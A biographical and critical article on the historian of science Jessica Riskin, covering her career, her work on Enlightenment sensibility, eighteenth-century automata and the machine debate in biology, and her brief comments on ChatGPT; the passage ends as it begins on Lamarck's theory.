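# Jessica Riskin: career and work on automata, living things and machine intelligence

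## Who is Jessica Riskin, and what has her career been?

Jessica Riskin is an American historian of science and the Frances and Charles Field Professor of History at Stanford University. She writes mainly about European science since the seventeenth century, especially in France, and about the history of attempts to build machines that behave like living things. Her books include *Science in the Age of Sensibility* (2002), on the place of feeling in French Enlightenment science, *The Restless Clock* (2016), on the argument over whether living things are machines, and *The Power of Life* (2026), on the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. Since 2023 she has also written about ChatGPT and what sort of intelligence, if any, such systems have.

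Three terms come up throughout her work. An automaton is a machine that moves by itself and imitates a living creature or one of its activities. In 1738, the French engineer Jacques Vaucanson built a famous one, a mechanical duck that moved its wings, drank water and seemed to digest its food. Mechanism is the view that material parts and their motions explain nature, including living bodies. Artificial life is the attempt to reproduce the processes of living things in machines, software or chemicals, often to understand them. The name dates from the late twentieth century, but Riskin also applies it to eighteenth-century attempts.

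In 2001, when she had just arrived at Stanford, Riskin explained how the history of automata bears on AI. She said in Stanford News Service's *Jessica Riskin* that people think of projects in artificial life and intelligence as too new to have a history, and so assume the philosophical and ethical problems are new too, when in fact "there's a long tradition of people struggling with them." She thought the people then building robots and simulated creatures had a great deal in common with Vaucanson, who built a clockwork duck, and his successors, above all the belief that a new technology might close the gap between machines and life. *A Sort of Buzzing Inside My Head*, her 2023 essay in The New York Review of Books, extends the point to language models. It traces the training methods behind ChatGPT to a 1950 paper by the mathematician Alan Turing, and the scientific ideal behind that paper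 to the clockwork philosophy of the seventeenth century. Her expertise is in where the field's assumptions about minds came from, not in what current models can do. Much of any argument between her and her critics would be about whether those assumptions still matter.

### Training

Riskin started out in physics. In 1984 she placed ninth in the Westinghouse Science Talent Search, a national competition for American high-school students, with a plasma physics project done at Columbia University under the physicist Gerald Navratil. At Harvard she moved toward history, earning a degree in History and Science in 1988. She wrote her honors thesis there under Stephen Jay Gould, a widely read paleontologist and evolutionary theorist. She returned to evolution much later, in a Stanford course on its history and in her book on Lamarck. She spent 1988–89 in Paris as an intern at the center for applied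 epistemology (the study of knowledge and how people acquire it) of the École polytechnique, an elite engineering school.

She then earned her PhD in history at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1995. Her Stanford University faculty profile, *Jessica Riskin*, lists a National Science Foundation fellowship from 1990 to 1993, then a Mellon fellowship in the humanities. Her adviser was John Heilbron, a historian of physics. Museo Galileo's *John Lewis Heilbron* (2023) records that he won the Sarton Medal, the History of Science Society's highest honor, in 1993, and the society's Pfizer Prize in 2001 for *The Sun in the Church*, a book about cathedrals that also served as solar observatories. Riskin later wrote the entry on Newtonianism for an Oxford reference work that he edited in 2003. In 2026 the journal *Isis* published her obituary of him and, in the same issue, her obituary of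 Evelyn Fox Keller, a physicist who became a historian and philosopher of biology.

The entry *Riskin, Jessica G* in the bibliographic database IsisCB gives the title of her dissertation as "The quarrel over method in natural science and politics during the late Enlightenment." The articles she published soon afterward also pair science with politics in their titles. One from 1998 concerns "a revolutionized science and a republican citizenry." Another from that year links electricity to economics among Benjamin Franklin's admirers in France, and a third, from 1999, is about a lawyer and a lightning rod. Automata do not appear in these titles because they came into her research a little later.

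### Posts

The table follows the dates on her Stanford profile.

| Years | Institution | Post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1995–1996 | Northwestern University | Postdoctoral fellow in history |
| 1996–1998 | Iowa State University | Assistant professor of history |
| 1997–1998 | Dibner Institute for the History of Science, MIT | Postdoctoral fellow |
| 1998–2001 | MIT, Program in Science, Technology and Society | Leo Marx assistant professor |
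| 2001–2007 | Stanford University | Assistant professor of history |
| 2007–2015 | Stanford University | Associate professor |
| 2008–2009 | Institut Jean Nicod, Paris | Visiting fellow |
| 2011–2012 | Sciences Po, Paris | First holder of the chair in *humanités scientifiques* |
| 2015–2021 | Stanford University | Professor |
| 2021– | Stanford University | Frances and Charles Field Professor |

The Iowa State and Dibner dates overlap because she spent the second year of her Iowa appointment back in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where she was also a visiting scholar at Harvard. The Stanford Daily's *Historian Jessica Riskin elected to American Philosophical Society* (2026) wrongly gives 2021 as the year she joined Stanford. She joined in 2001 and was appointed to the Field chair in 2021.

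The move from MIT to Stanford is the one Riskin has explained in public. MIT's program was a science studies department, which brings together historians, anthropologists and others who study science and technology. It was nominally the more interdisciplinary place, and she told Stanford News Service that her job there had been "perfect." But she said that everyone in such a department cares about "exactly the same kinds of things you're interested in." She missed having colleagues who worked on the history of something else, and she wanted to teach more humanities students than MIT could offer. Stanford had strong science and engineering and a large history department, which then had more than 170 majors.

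Riskin seems to have preferred working around people outside her specialty, which is slightly unusual in her field, since specialists in a small discipline often want other specialists nearby. In 2026 she was still saying that she looks for chances to talk with people in other fields, because "we really need each other."

Riskin has also had lasting ties to Paris. She spent 2008–09 at the Institut Jean Nicod, a center for philosophy and cognitive science. She also held a chair in "scientific humanities" at Sciences Po, a university that specializes in the social sciences and politics, and returned in 2013 to organize a conference there on theories of evolution and the history of populations. In 2018 she became director of the France-Stanford Center for Interdisciplinary Studies, which supports joint work between Stanford and French scholars. Her Stanford profile lists her as the current director,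 but other biographical information says she left the post in 2024. University profiles often go uncorrected after a job ends, so the 2024 date is plausible but unconfirmed.

At Stanford, Riskin co-chaired the program in history and philosophy of science and technology from 2007 to 2012 and was vice chair of the history department from 2017 to 2021. She also sat on the council of the History of Science Society from 2009 to 2012 and joined the editorial board of *Isis* in 2013.

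Riskin has long written for general readers as well as academics. Between 1999 and 2003 she published several pieces in the French science monthly *La Recherche*, including one whose title translates as "The duck, the man and the robot." Since then she has written mostly for American reviews. In 2019 she attacked Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* in the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, and in 2025 she reviewed the biologist Robert Sapolsky's case against free will for *The New York Review of Books*.

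### Teaching

In her first year at Stanford, 2001–02, Riskin taught four courses, two of which came directly out of her new research on artificial life. "The Prehistory of Computers" covered calculating machines, scientific instruments and artificial languages, along with the beliefs and goals people had attached to them. "Machines and the Nature of Life and Mind" examined the use of machines to simulate life and intelligence. Of the two broader courses, one covered how people came to think of facts as independent things that can be observed, written down and published, an idea Riskin dates to the Scientific Revolution. The other compared Aristotelian, Newtonian and Einsteinian ways of experiencing the world.

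She also had a small part in a 2016 Stanford course, "The Boundaries of Humanity: Humans, Animals, and Machines in the Age of Biotechnology." William Hurlbut, who works in neurobiology, and the anthropologist William Durham taught it and invited guests for most sessions. According to Boundaries of Humanity's *2016 Stanford Course*, Riskin and the historian James Sheehan spoke at the first of nineteen classes, on historical perspectives on human distinction and human flourishing. Other guests, including engineers and a neurosurgery researcher, spoke at later sessions on chimeras, cyborgs and robots.

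Riskin's recent course listings are mostly typical of an early modernist. She is listed as teaching "The Scientific Revolution" every year from 2023–24 through 2026–27, along with courses on the Enlightenment, the history of evolution, science between 1500 and 1800, and the idea of the ape in history, science, art and film. Her winter 2027 listing includes "The Techies and The Fuzzies: A History of the Two Cultures Problem." The "two cultures" are the sciences and the humanities, which the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow described in 1959 as groups that could barely talk to each other; "techies" and "fuzzies" are Stanford slang for their students. None of these courses has AI in its title. A course can cover AI without naming it in the title, and Stanford lists her as affiliated with its Symbolic Systems Program, where students combine computing with philosophy, linguistics and psychology.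 Still, it would be wrong to say that she regularly teaches AI. She teaches the history of science, and in 2001–02 a good part of that teaching was on the history of thinking machines.

Riskin wrote in The New York Review of Books that in the spring of 2023 she and the teaching assistants in her lecture course became expert at spotting AI-generated essays. They recognized the essays by a "flat, featureless feel," which she called "the literary equivalent of fluorescent lighting." She was answering people who thought ChatGPT had passed Turing's test for machine intelligence because readers could not easily tell its prose from a person's. She replied that readers could tell the difference with a little practice.

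This is weak evidence. A teacher knows about the AI-written essays she caught, not the ones she missed, and Riskin gives no count of either, or of honest students who simply wrote flat prose. A proper test would have graders sort a mix of essays of known origin without being told which were which. She wisely qualified the claim with "at least for the moment," since the programs were changing quickly. Her remark is about one course in the first spring after ChatGPT's release and shouldn't be applied to the models of late 2026.

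### Prizes and memberships

In 2003, Riskin received two awards that gave her time for research. One was a Charles A. Ryskamp Research Fellowship from the American Council of Learned Societies, which supported humanities scholars who had done notable work but did not yet have tenure. The other was a Scholar's Award from the National Science Foundation's program in science and technology studies, which funds historical, philosophical and social research on science. She was already working on automata by then, so both awards probably supported that project.

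Her first book won the J. Russell Major Prize, which the American Historical Association gives each year for the best work in English on any aspect of French history. Her faculty profile dates the prize to 2004, while Adami (2026), in *Stanford scholar elected to the American Philosophical Society*, dates it to 2003. The dates probably differ because the association planned to announce its 2003 prizes at a meeting on January 9, 2004, as its *2004 General Meeting* (2003) shows. Minnesota State University Moorhead's *The J. Russell Major Prize* lists Riskin as the winner for 2003 and Steven Englund's biography of Napoleon for 2004. Hers was therefore the 2003 prize, which she would have received in January 2004. It was awarded for a book about France and is not an endorsement of her later claims about machines.

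In 2021 the American Philosophical Society, a learned society in Philadelphia, gave *The Restless Clock* its Patrick Suppes Prize in the History of Science. The prize rotates each year among philosophy of science, psychology or neuroscience, and history of science, and in history years it goes to an outstanding book from the preceding six years. The society's *2021 Patrick Suppes Prize in the History of Science* also calls for detailed analysis of systematic scientific findings "using quantitative and mathematical methods." That wording fits a study of ancient astronomy better than a history of automata, so the committee evidently interpreted it loosely. Its members included the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji and the philosopher Susan Wolf as well as historians of science, and they praised Riskin for recasting an old debate about whether life needs some special principle beyond matter. The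 award is decent evidence that the book impressed serious readers outside her specialty. But the committee included no practicing biologists, and much of the book's argument is about how biologists explain things.

The same society elected her a member on May 1, 2026. Benjamin Franklin founded it in 1743 to promote "useful knowledge," and one of Riskin's first articles was about his French followers. Existing members nominate new ones, and election honors extraordinary accomplishment in any field. Unlike the Suppes Prize, it recognizes a whole career. The American Philosophical Society's *APS Elects 2026 Class of New Members* (2026) lists 42 people, with Riskin among the humanists. It also lists Ray Kurzweil, the Google engineer and futurist, under mathematics and the physical sciences. Both had spoken in the 2016 course on the boundaries of humanity. Riskin told Adami that she found the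 society's mixture of disciplines especially exciting.

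## How did her research move from Enlightenment feeling to artificial life?

Riskin's first book is about people who thought they learned about nature partly through their emotions. Within a few years, she had moved on to her next project, about people who built machines to imitate living things. She has said how she thinks the two subjects connect.

### Feeling as a way of knowing

Empiricism is the view that knowledge comes from observation and experiment. In *Science in the Age of Sensibility*, Riskin (2002) argues that in eighteenth-century France it also involved emotion, which the word does not suggest today. The French believed in sensibility, the idea that physical sensation and emotion are a single responsiveness to the world, so they thought a person who observed nature properly was also moved by it. Riskin calls their way of doing science "sentimental empiricism."

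French philosophers of the time tied perception and learning to feeling. In 1754 Étienne Bonnot de Condillac asked his readers to imagine a statue that acquires one sense at a time, beginning with smell. The statue starts to pay attention, remember and compare only because smells please or displease it. In 1749 Denis Diderot had already suspected that blind people were less compassionate, since they could not tell a man who was silently bleeding from one who was urinating. The argument is bad, but it shows how closely he tied perception to compassion. Riskin shows that ideas like these about vision, together with cataract operations, shaped the first school for the blind.

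She also finds feeling in physics. Benjamin Franklin explained the Leyden jar, a glass jar that stores electric charge, by saying that one side had too much electrical fluid and the other too little, and that the fluid tended to restore the balance. In *Poor Richard's Leyden Jar*, Riskin (1998) argues that Franklin's science was teleological, meaning that it explained events by purposes in nature, and that this can account for its extraordinary popularity in France. In the book she adds that a physics in which nature has desires appealed to French economic reformers. The appeal of these ideas can't be the whole explanation, because lightning rods worked and Franklin was very good at cultivating his fame in Paris.

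Lloyd (2013), in *The Discourse of Sensibility*, credits Riskin and the historian Peter Hanns Reill with showing at length that sensibility reached physics and chemistry as well as novels and medicine. Lloyd also thinks that the familiar split between an Enlightenment of reason and an Enlightenment of sentiment owes a lot to how modern universities divide up their departments. But Lloyd notes that in the eighteenth century "sensibility," "sentiment," "sensation" and "sympathy" were imprecise words that "bleed into one another." Words that loose are easy to find almost anywhere, and a historian who finds one in both an electrical theory and a school for the blind may have found two different things, so Riskin's argument depends a lot on the individual cases.

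### A lightning rod in court

In the early 1780s a retired barrister named de Vissery, who lived at Saint-Omer in northern France, put up a lightning rod. It was on his own chimney according to the journal's abstract of Riskin's article on the case, but on his neighbor's according to Stanford's repository summary of *The Lawyer and the Lightning Rod* (Riskin 1999). The rod greatly agitated the neighbors, as The Irish Times' *Defence conducted on behalf of lightning rods* recounts. The town's aldermen ordered de Vissery to take it down, and he appealed to a court in Arras. His lawyer in 1783 was Maximilien Robespierre, then twenty-five and unknown.

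The judges were not physicists, which was a problem for both sides. Accepting what physicists told them would give away the court's authority, but ignoring the physicists would probably let the neighbors' fear decide the case. In Riskin's reconstruction, Robespierre argued that judges need not defer to scientific experts because they had only to consider the facts, which took no expertise. Physicists and jurists at the time both held that knowledge rested on observed facts, so he was appealing to something the judges already believed. He won, and a leading French periodical praised the speeches of a man "hardly out of adolescence."

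Robespierre claimed that the facts needed no expert, but he and his senior colleague had prepared the case by writing to natural philosophers and legal scholars, who had already picked out and interpreted those facts. Riskin calls the speech "a first approximation" of an argument that Robespierre went on making for a decade, with growing authority. In 1783 he told judges that they could do without scientists, and by 1792 he had extended the argument to judges themselves. That December, according to an essay in The Public Domain Review (2017), he urged the National Convention to execute Louis XVI without a trial, on the ground that "A people does not judge as does a court of law."

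The case is only half useful as evidence for *sentimental* empiricism, though. It shows how politically powerful the claim was that anybody can judge a fact, but the emotion is harder to find. The neighbors were the ones with strong feelings, and they lost to a lawyer who told the court to look at the facts. In her article's abstract, Riskin writes of "empiricist dogma" and does not mention feeling.

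### The mesmerism investigation

Her other major test case, which involves a great deal of feeling, is what Franz Anton Mesmer called animal magnetism. Mesmer, a physician from Vienna, told Parisians that an invisible fluid ran through all living bodies and that he could cure the sick by directing it. His patients often went into convulsions, which he regarded as part of the cure. In 1784 the king appointed a commission of physicians and members of the Academy of Sciences, including Franklin and the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, to investigate. Mesmer would not cooperate, so the commissioners worked with his follower Charles Deslon.

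The commissioners decided against counting cures, since sick people recover for many reasons, and asked instead whether the fluid existed. Nobody could see or smell it, so the only evidence for it was its effect on people, and the commissioners set out to separate what was done to a patient from what the patient believed. In Franklin's garden, Deslon magnetized one tree. The commissioners then led a blindfolded boy to four other trees, and he fainted at the fourth. At Lavoisier's house, a woman had a crisis after drinking from an ordinary cup, then drank calmly from one that Deslon had magnetized. The commissioners concluded that imagination alone could produce convulsions and that magnetism had no effect without it.

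Riskin's chapter on this is titled "The Mesmerism Investigation and the Crisis of Sensibilist Science," and the boy's case shows why there would be a crisis. He really did faint and feel something powerful, but no fluid had caused it. If imagination can produce sensations as strong as real ones, people who build their knowledge on sensation need something other than sensation to tell the two apart.

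But the episode also poses a problem for her thesis. The commissioners, who included Franklin and Lavoisier, two of the main figures in her book, designed their tests so that nobody's feelings could settle the answer. One could conclude that unemotional empiricism had existed all along, and that good experimenters used it when something important was at stake. Stanford University's 2001 profile of Riskin gives the strong version of her claim, that eighteenth-century scientists believed observation and emotion were inseparable. The mesmerism tests are hard to reconcile with that version, because the commissioners evidently knew how to take emotion out of an experiment. The tests fit better with a weaker claim, that many of these people usually thought and wrote as if the two went together. The weaker claim is still interesting, and it conflicts with the usual picture of the Age of Reason.

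### From observing to building

By 2001, with the book still in press, Riskin had been working on automata for several years. She told the university's news service that the two projects were closely related. Both started from the eighteenth-century belief in the importance of the physical world, and both concerned what people count as knowledge. Empiricists equate knowing a thing with observing it, while researchers in artificial life equate it with building it.

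That is too neat to be a full account of either group, since someone who wants to build a mechanical duck should observe real ducks first. But building can expose omissions that an observer might never notice, because a machine missing a necessary part won't work unless the builder cheats.

Riskin had read about automata for years and had assumed that eighteenth-century writers were being flowery when they raved about how lifelike the machines were. Around 1999, she went to Europe to see the surviving ones, and the experience supported those writers' descriptions. She asked herself afterward, "How could I possibly have thought I knew anything about these" without seeing them.

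### The duck

Riskin could not go and see the most famous automaton, Vaucanson's duck, because it disappeared in the nineteenth century. Vaucanson exhibited it in Paris in 1738 and charged about a week's wages for admission. Thirty moving levers and hundreds of interlocking parts let the duck flap, drink, stand up, sit down and preen itself. People most wanted to see it digest. It swallowed corn and, after a short pause, excreted. Vaucanson said its methods were "copied from Nature."

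The duck's digestion was faked. The corn stopped in a container at the base of the throat, and shortly after the duck ate, the mechanism pushed out artificial excrement from a second container at the rear, loaded before the show. A careful observer worked this out in 1783, forty-five years after the first exhibition. According to Riskin, one clue was that the pause was much too short for anything to have dissolved the grain.

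Vaucanson imitated the wings and joints faithfully but faked the gut. Riskin suggests that this reflected a belief at the time that clockwork could reproduce simple mechanical parts, such as muscles and bones, but not complex, messy ones, such as intestines.

One hoax is thin evidence for this. Vaucanson was selling tickets, and a fake gut was cheaper than a real one whatever he believed about the limits of machinery. The trick could also only impress people who found mechanical digestion believable, so at least some of the Parisians who paid to get in must have placed those limits elsewhere. Riskin's wider claim holds up better. She thinks people of the period were torn between the idea that life is fundamentally mechanical and the suspicion that parts of it would always be out of reach, and a duck with genuine mechanical wings and a fake gut fits that very well. The spectators knew that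 it was not alive, she said in 2001, but they thought "you might one day be able really to produce an artificial creature."

### Looms, lungs and voices

Riskin gave a talk on the duck at Berkeley in early 2001. McCarty (2001) mentioned it in *14.0700 automata*, a message to an e-mail group for scholars who use computers. In 2003 she published the work in the journal *Critical Inquiry* as "The Defecating Duck, or, the Ambiguous Origins of Artificial Life." The ambiguity in the title is the tension just described. She treats Vaucanson's machines as experiments to find out which features of living creatures a machine could reproduce, and what the successes and failures showed about the creatures.

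The article also covers Vaucanson's work in industry. The French government made him inspector of silk manufacture in 1741, and in the 1740s he designed an automatic loom. Its advertised advantage was that an ox or an ass could power it and produce better cloth than the best silk workers. Weaving fine silk had been highly skilled work. Once a machine could do it, people could conclude either that the machine was intelligent or that weaving had never needed much intelligence, and Vaucanson's admirers preferred the second conclusion. Riskin argues that people redraw the line between intelligent and merely mechanical work when a new machine appears, and that workers lose standing when their work comes to be seen as mechanical.

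The silk workers of Lyon had some idea of this. In 1744 they rioted over new regulations that Vaucanson had helped to write, and he had to flee the city. But the loom never came into wide use, and it is much better evidence of what people were prepared to say about weavers than of a machine having changed their work.

Her second article of 2003, "Eighteenth-Century Wetware," is about the materials used to build automata. "Wetware" is computing slang for living tissue, especially the brain. Earlier makers had been content with figures that moved, even if they looked stiff. Riskin argues that eighteenth-century makers wanted their figures to seem alive, and so turned to softer, more organic materials such as leather, papier-mâché and wood.

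The best surviving automata are by the Swiss inventor Pierre Jaquet-Droz. His Lady-Musician of 1774 plays five melodies on a keyboard. Her eyes follow her fingers and she breathes in time with the music, so she seems to feel it. The breathing doesn't affect the sound, but Jaquet-Droz added it because a creature that plays with emotion ought to breathe. Here the machines come quite close to the subject of Riskin's first book. Jaquet-Droz also made a boy at a writing desk, one of the earliest complex programmable machines. Wheels inside the figure control the hand, and an operator can set them to make the boy write any message of up to forty letters.

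The Hungarian inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen spent about two decades on a speaking machine, which he described in a book of 1791. It had bellows for lungs, a vibrating reed for vocal cords and a flexible mouth that the operator shaped by hand, and it could pronounce words. Kempelen also built the Turk, a fraudulent chess-playing automaton with a human player hidden inside, but his speaking machine was genuine and worked by imitating soft organs. By the 1780s, then, at least one inventor thought machines could imitate the body's soft, wet insides, even if the duck suggests that makers in 1738 thought machines could manage only bones.

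In 2016, Riskin returned to these figures for general readers in *Frolicsome Engines*, an essay for the online magazine The Public Domain Review. The essay begins the history of robotics and artificial intelligence centuries before Turing, and its examples include talking busts and mechanical figures of Christ as well as the duck.

### A workshop and a change of title

In October 2003 Riskin brought other scholars into the subject with a workshop on the history and philosophy of artificial life at the Stanford Humanities Center. It led to *Genesis Redux*, a collection of seventeen essays that she edited and published in 2007. Sylvia Berryman wrote on the imitation of life in ancient Greek philosophy, Anthony Grafton on a fifteenth-century engineer's mechanical devil, and William Newman on the homunculus, the tiny man that alchemists hoped to grow. Some contributors were not historians, including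 Keller, the former physicist, and Justine Cassell, who designs computer characters that hold conversations.

Riskin called her introduction to *Genesis Redux* "The Sistine Gap," after the space between God's finger and Adam's on Michelangelo's ceiling. The book's main claim is that people who built artificial creatures rarely set out to reduce life and mind to mechanism, and generally left a role for something nonmechanical. On this view, a history of artificial life also covers ideas about the soul.

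The collection's seventeen essays can't establish what builders "generally" did, because an editor with this interest will tend to find contributors who share it, and a maker who thought the soul was nonsense might have written less about it. But a few good counterexamples are enough to refute the opposite generalization, that building a mechanical creature commits the builder to a mechanical view of life, and the collection can provide those.

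In *Jessica Riskin (ed.), Genesis Redux*, a review of the collection for the *British Journal for the History of Science*, Stegenga (2009) admits that he had thought research on artificial life was a product of "the age of science fiction." The essays persuaded him that it was older, with examples from ancient, early modern and modern science.

Meanwhile, Riskin's own book kept changing. In 2001 its working title was *The Defecating Duck, or, the Very Early History of Artificial Life and Intelligence*, and it was to cover machines that simulated life and intelligence from the late seventeenth century to the early twentieth. By December 2006, when she spoke to Stanford's seminar on science, technology and society, the title was *Mind Out of Matter*, according to a notice on SUpost (2006), a Stanford listings site. The new title referred to the older and broader philosophical problem of how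 material things could come to think, rather than to a particular machine. The book came out in 2016 as *The Restless Clock*.

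## What does she argue about machines and living things?

*The Restless Clock* is about a quarrel between people who agreed that living things are machines. In what Riskin calls passive mechanism, a living thing is a device that outside forces shape and set in motion. In the rival view, which she calls active mechanism, a living thing is just as material, but it makes and transforms itself. Riskin thinks this disagreement about what a machine could be was more important than any conflict between science and the soul. In *More than Machines*, the historian of science Shapin (2016) wrote that her greatest contribution was to ask what people in the past thought machines were when they compared themselves to clocks and pumps.

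### Lifelike machines and how they worked

Riskin starts by showing that automata were common in Europe long before Vaucanson. In "Frolicsome Engines," she describes a mechanical Christ at Boxley Abbey in Kent that rolled its eyes, bit its lip and looked pleased or offended. At the French chateau of Hesdin, one machine sprayed ladies who stepped on it, and a lectern soaked and blackened anyone who tried to read its book of ballads. When the essayist Michel de Montaigne toured Europe in 1580–81, he saw so many trick fountains that they bored him.

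Riskin infers from the machines in churches that medieval Catholicism made no sharp distinction between matter and spirit. The critic Scialabba (2016), in *The Difference It Makes*, replies that this was true of popular piety but not of theology. Theologians taught that a person's material body and spiritual soul were absolutely different. He seems right about the doctrine, but Riskin's next step requires only that people were used to machines that seemed lively, and the lectern at Hesdin is enough to show that.

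Running water could move a figure, but a complicated performance needed something to control the order of events. From about 1600, makers used a pinned cylinder, a turning barrel with pegs that trip levers, as in a music box. On the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape, Riskin described a design by the French engineer Isaac de Caus in which a water wheel turns a barrel that drives a flock of twittering birds and an owl. The birds freeze when the owl turns to face them and start up again when it turns away. They seem afraid of the owl, but they can't detect it. The same mechanism that turns the owl towards them also stops them.

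Riskin traces a continuous line from these barrels to automatic looms, the punch cards that controlled them, the calculating engines of the English mathematician Charles Babbage, and modern computers. A card is a series of holes and spaces, just as a barrel is a series of pins and spaces. On Mindscape she said Babbage modeled both his Difference Engine and his Analytical Engine on the loom, but only the Analytical Engine borrowed the loom's cards. The Difference Engine calculated tables by repeated addition, without cards.

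In "Frolicsome Engines," Riskin warns against reading too much into this line. She points out that calling a pinned barrel a programming device is an anachronism, because nobody had the concepts of programming or information until the mid-twentieth century. Babbage and the loom designers were thinking about the division of labor and wanted to separate mindless work from intelligent work.

The line is good evidence about the ancestry of stored instructions. A maker could change what a machine did by changing only the barrel, and that is a big part of what a computer is. But AI shares this ancestry with ordinary software, such as payroll programs. Today's AI systems get most of their abilities from training, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside them to reduce their errors, whereas a barrel cannot move its own pins after a bad performance. The history of statistics and of theories about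 nerves is a better place to look for the ancestors of training.

Riskin's history of intuitions about machines is more interesting than her history of machine parts. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because a player has to respond to an opponent and machines can't. Riskin's engineering students found this reasoning bizarre. Descartes would have found it bizarre too, since the machines he knew seemed to respond to people all the time.

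### Descartes and the designer

Descartes once lived near the royal palace at Saint-Germain-en-Laye, where the engineer Tomaso Francini had built grottoes full of water-driven figures. Descartes described a grotto in which a figure of the goddess Diana fled when a visitor stepped inside. Riskin thinks he probably saw the Saint-Germain grottoes himself, though nobody can prove it. Descartes concluded that one could explain a living body in the same way as clockwork, by its material parts and how they move, but not that animals were literally clockwork.

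Aristotle had given plants a soul for growth, animals another for sensation, and people a third for reason. Descartes kept only the rational soul. Riskin argues that his animal-machine was still warm and responsive, and that it came to look dead and passive because he had set it beside a rational soul that had no body.

"Mechanical" did not yet have to mean passive, and Riskin's best example is William Harvey, the English physician who compared the heart to a pump. In University of Chicago Press' *August excerpt* (2016) from the book, she describes how Harvey watched a chick embryo form and compared it to an automaton in which one wheel moves another. But the parts of his automaton stayed in place and changed in hardness, softness and color instead of pushing each other. Harvey told his students in 1616 that anatomy was "philosophical, medical and mechanical." Riskin argues that historians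 who try to sort him into mechanists and non-mechanists are using a distinction that had not yet settled.

The argument from design helped settle it. In the seventeenth century, John Ray and Robert Boyle studied the fine structure of things like eyes and insects and took their intricacy as evidence of a rational God. This argument works best if the creature contributes nothing to its own design. In *Dilemmas of a Modern Machine-Man* (2015), a working draft of the book's introduction, Riskin says that natural philosophers "outsourced" perception, will and purpose to God. She argues that those who described living things in the most rigidly mechanical terms relied on theology to do so. Carroll admitted that he had always associated the machine view with naturalism and the alternative with magic. Riskin was delighted, because reversing that association is her main point.

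### The restless clock and the yelping watch

Philosophers who didn't want God in their explanations needed another kind of machine, one with its activity inside it. The book's title comes from a remark by the German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz. He noted that the German word for the balance of a clock, *Unruhe*, also means disquiet, and he took this as a model of our bodies, "which can never be perfectly at their ease." The balance swings back and forth to keep the clock's time, and the clock stops if it comes to rest. Leibniz saw agitation in clockwork, which other people associated with obedience.

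Leibniz is an awkward founder for the tradition of active mechanism, which the draft introduction describes as a science that would not rely on a supernatural God. Leibniz relied heavily on God, who he said had arranged the harmony among all the basic units of the universe, and he held that the principles behind mechanism were metaphysical. Scialabba quotes him on this and adds that he is inclined to pardon Voltaire for making fun of Leibniz in *Candide*.

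The French materialists of the next century fit much better. Julien Offray de La Mettrie, the author of *Man a Machine*, and Denis Diderot dropped the last of Aristotle's three souls, so matter had to account for reason too. La Mettrie thought the secret was organization, an arrangement of active parts. The favorite image was now a loom that weaves itself. They reasoned that since no one had arranged the parts from outside, the parts must have arranged themselves over a very long time. Some of the first theories that species change came out of this reasoning.

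Riskin illustrates the difference with the most famous version of the argument from design. In 1802 the English clergyman William Paley wrote that if he kicked a stone on a heath, he might suppose it had always been there, but if he found a watch, he would know it had a maker. Riskin points out that Paley's watch just lies there. "What if it yelped and scuttled away?" she asked Carroll. A walker might then think the watch had got there by itself and be less likely to look for a maker.

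This is a good way to show what Paley took for granted, but it does little to weaken his argument. Her own examples count against her, because nobody doubted that an engineer was responsible for the Diana that fled from visitors or the machines at Hesdin that attacked them. In *Natural Theology*, Paley also imagined a watch that could produce other watches, and said that it would only make him admire the maker more. To get rid of the watchmaker, one has to explain how watches could come to exist without one, and neither making the watch yelp nor calling it an agent explains that.

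### Was Darwin torn?

Charles Darwin did have such an explanation, and Riskin thinks he built it from both traditions. He had known Paley almost by heart as a student at Cambridge. From the design tradition he took the idea that the parts of an organism are fitted to their functions, but he replaced God with natural selection. He also accepted Lamarck's view that animals change their bodies slightly through what they do and pass the changes on. Darwin called this the inherited effects of use and disuse, and kept it in every edition of *On the Origin of Species*. In *Was Lamarck Right About Evolution?*, a review of Riskin's later book in Skeptic, the literary scholar George Levine notes that "use and disuse" appears in the last paragraph of the *Origin*.

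Riskin's claims about Darwin are well supported, but she overstates the case in an essay for The Human Evolution Blog's *In Defense of Lamarck* (2016), where she writes that "every major Darwinist" until the end of the nineteenth century was really a Lamarckian. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently, rejected Lamarck's account of the giraffe's neck in the 1858 paper that announced the theory.

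According to Riskin, the German biologist August Weismann then removed Lamarck's ideas from Darwinism. He held that nothing that happens to the cells of the body can alter the egg and sperm cells, so experience can't affect heredity. To show this, he cut the tails off several generations of mice, and their offspring grew normal tails. Riskin says he knew that this did not test Lamarck's ideas, since Lamarck had written about habits, not amputations. She also quotes Weismann's statement that "without teleology, there would be no mechanism." Teleology means purpose, and Weismann located it in a divine first cause. His ideas reached the United States partly through Ernst Mayr, one of the main figures of the modern synthesis. Mayr's teacher in Berlin had written that an animal does not act but is acted upon.

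On Mindscape, Riskin summed this up by calling Richard Dawkins, "ironically," the heir to Paley. She means that if an organism is totally passive, "it suggests that agency is somewhere else," and that historically people attributed that agency to God. She doesn't mean that Dawkins, a militant atheist, is secretly religious.

Riskin treats agency as something that must turn up in one place if it is missing from another, but it may not have to be anywhere. Natural selection produces fitted parts without anyone intending them. Individuals vary, some leave more offspring, and the result looks designed. A Darwinian can accept all of her history, including the part about Weismann's first cause, and still say that the theory works without such a cause. An idea's origin can explain why people find it natural, but it doesn't settle whether the idea is true.

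Scialabba objects instead that he can't tell a world with agency from a world without it. *The Restless Clock* opens with an 1868 joke by Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's defender, who said that we no more need "vitality" to explain life than "aquosity" to explain water. Riskin defines agency as an intrinsic capacity to act in the world. Scialabba answers that the only way to know whether something has this capacity is to see it act, so the word adds nothing. If she replied that the idea raises new questions, he would want to know which ones. The book seems to have left him without a good answer, but her next book offers some.

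### Lamarck's theory

When Riskin had nearly finished writing *The Restless Clock*, she realized that Lamarck was the hero of active mechanism and that she had given him only a small part. It was too late to start over, so she wrote a separate book about him.

Lamarck (1744–1829) trained for the priesthood, then became a soldier and later a botanist. At about fifty he became professor of insects and worms at the natural history museum in Paris, because other botanists already held the botany posts. He coined the word "invertebrates" for the animals in his charge, and in 1802 he used the word *biologie* for a separate science of life. His theory of evolution has two parts.

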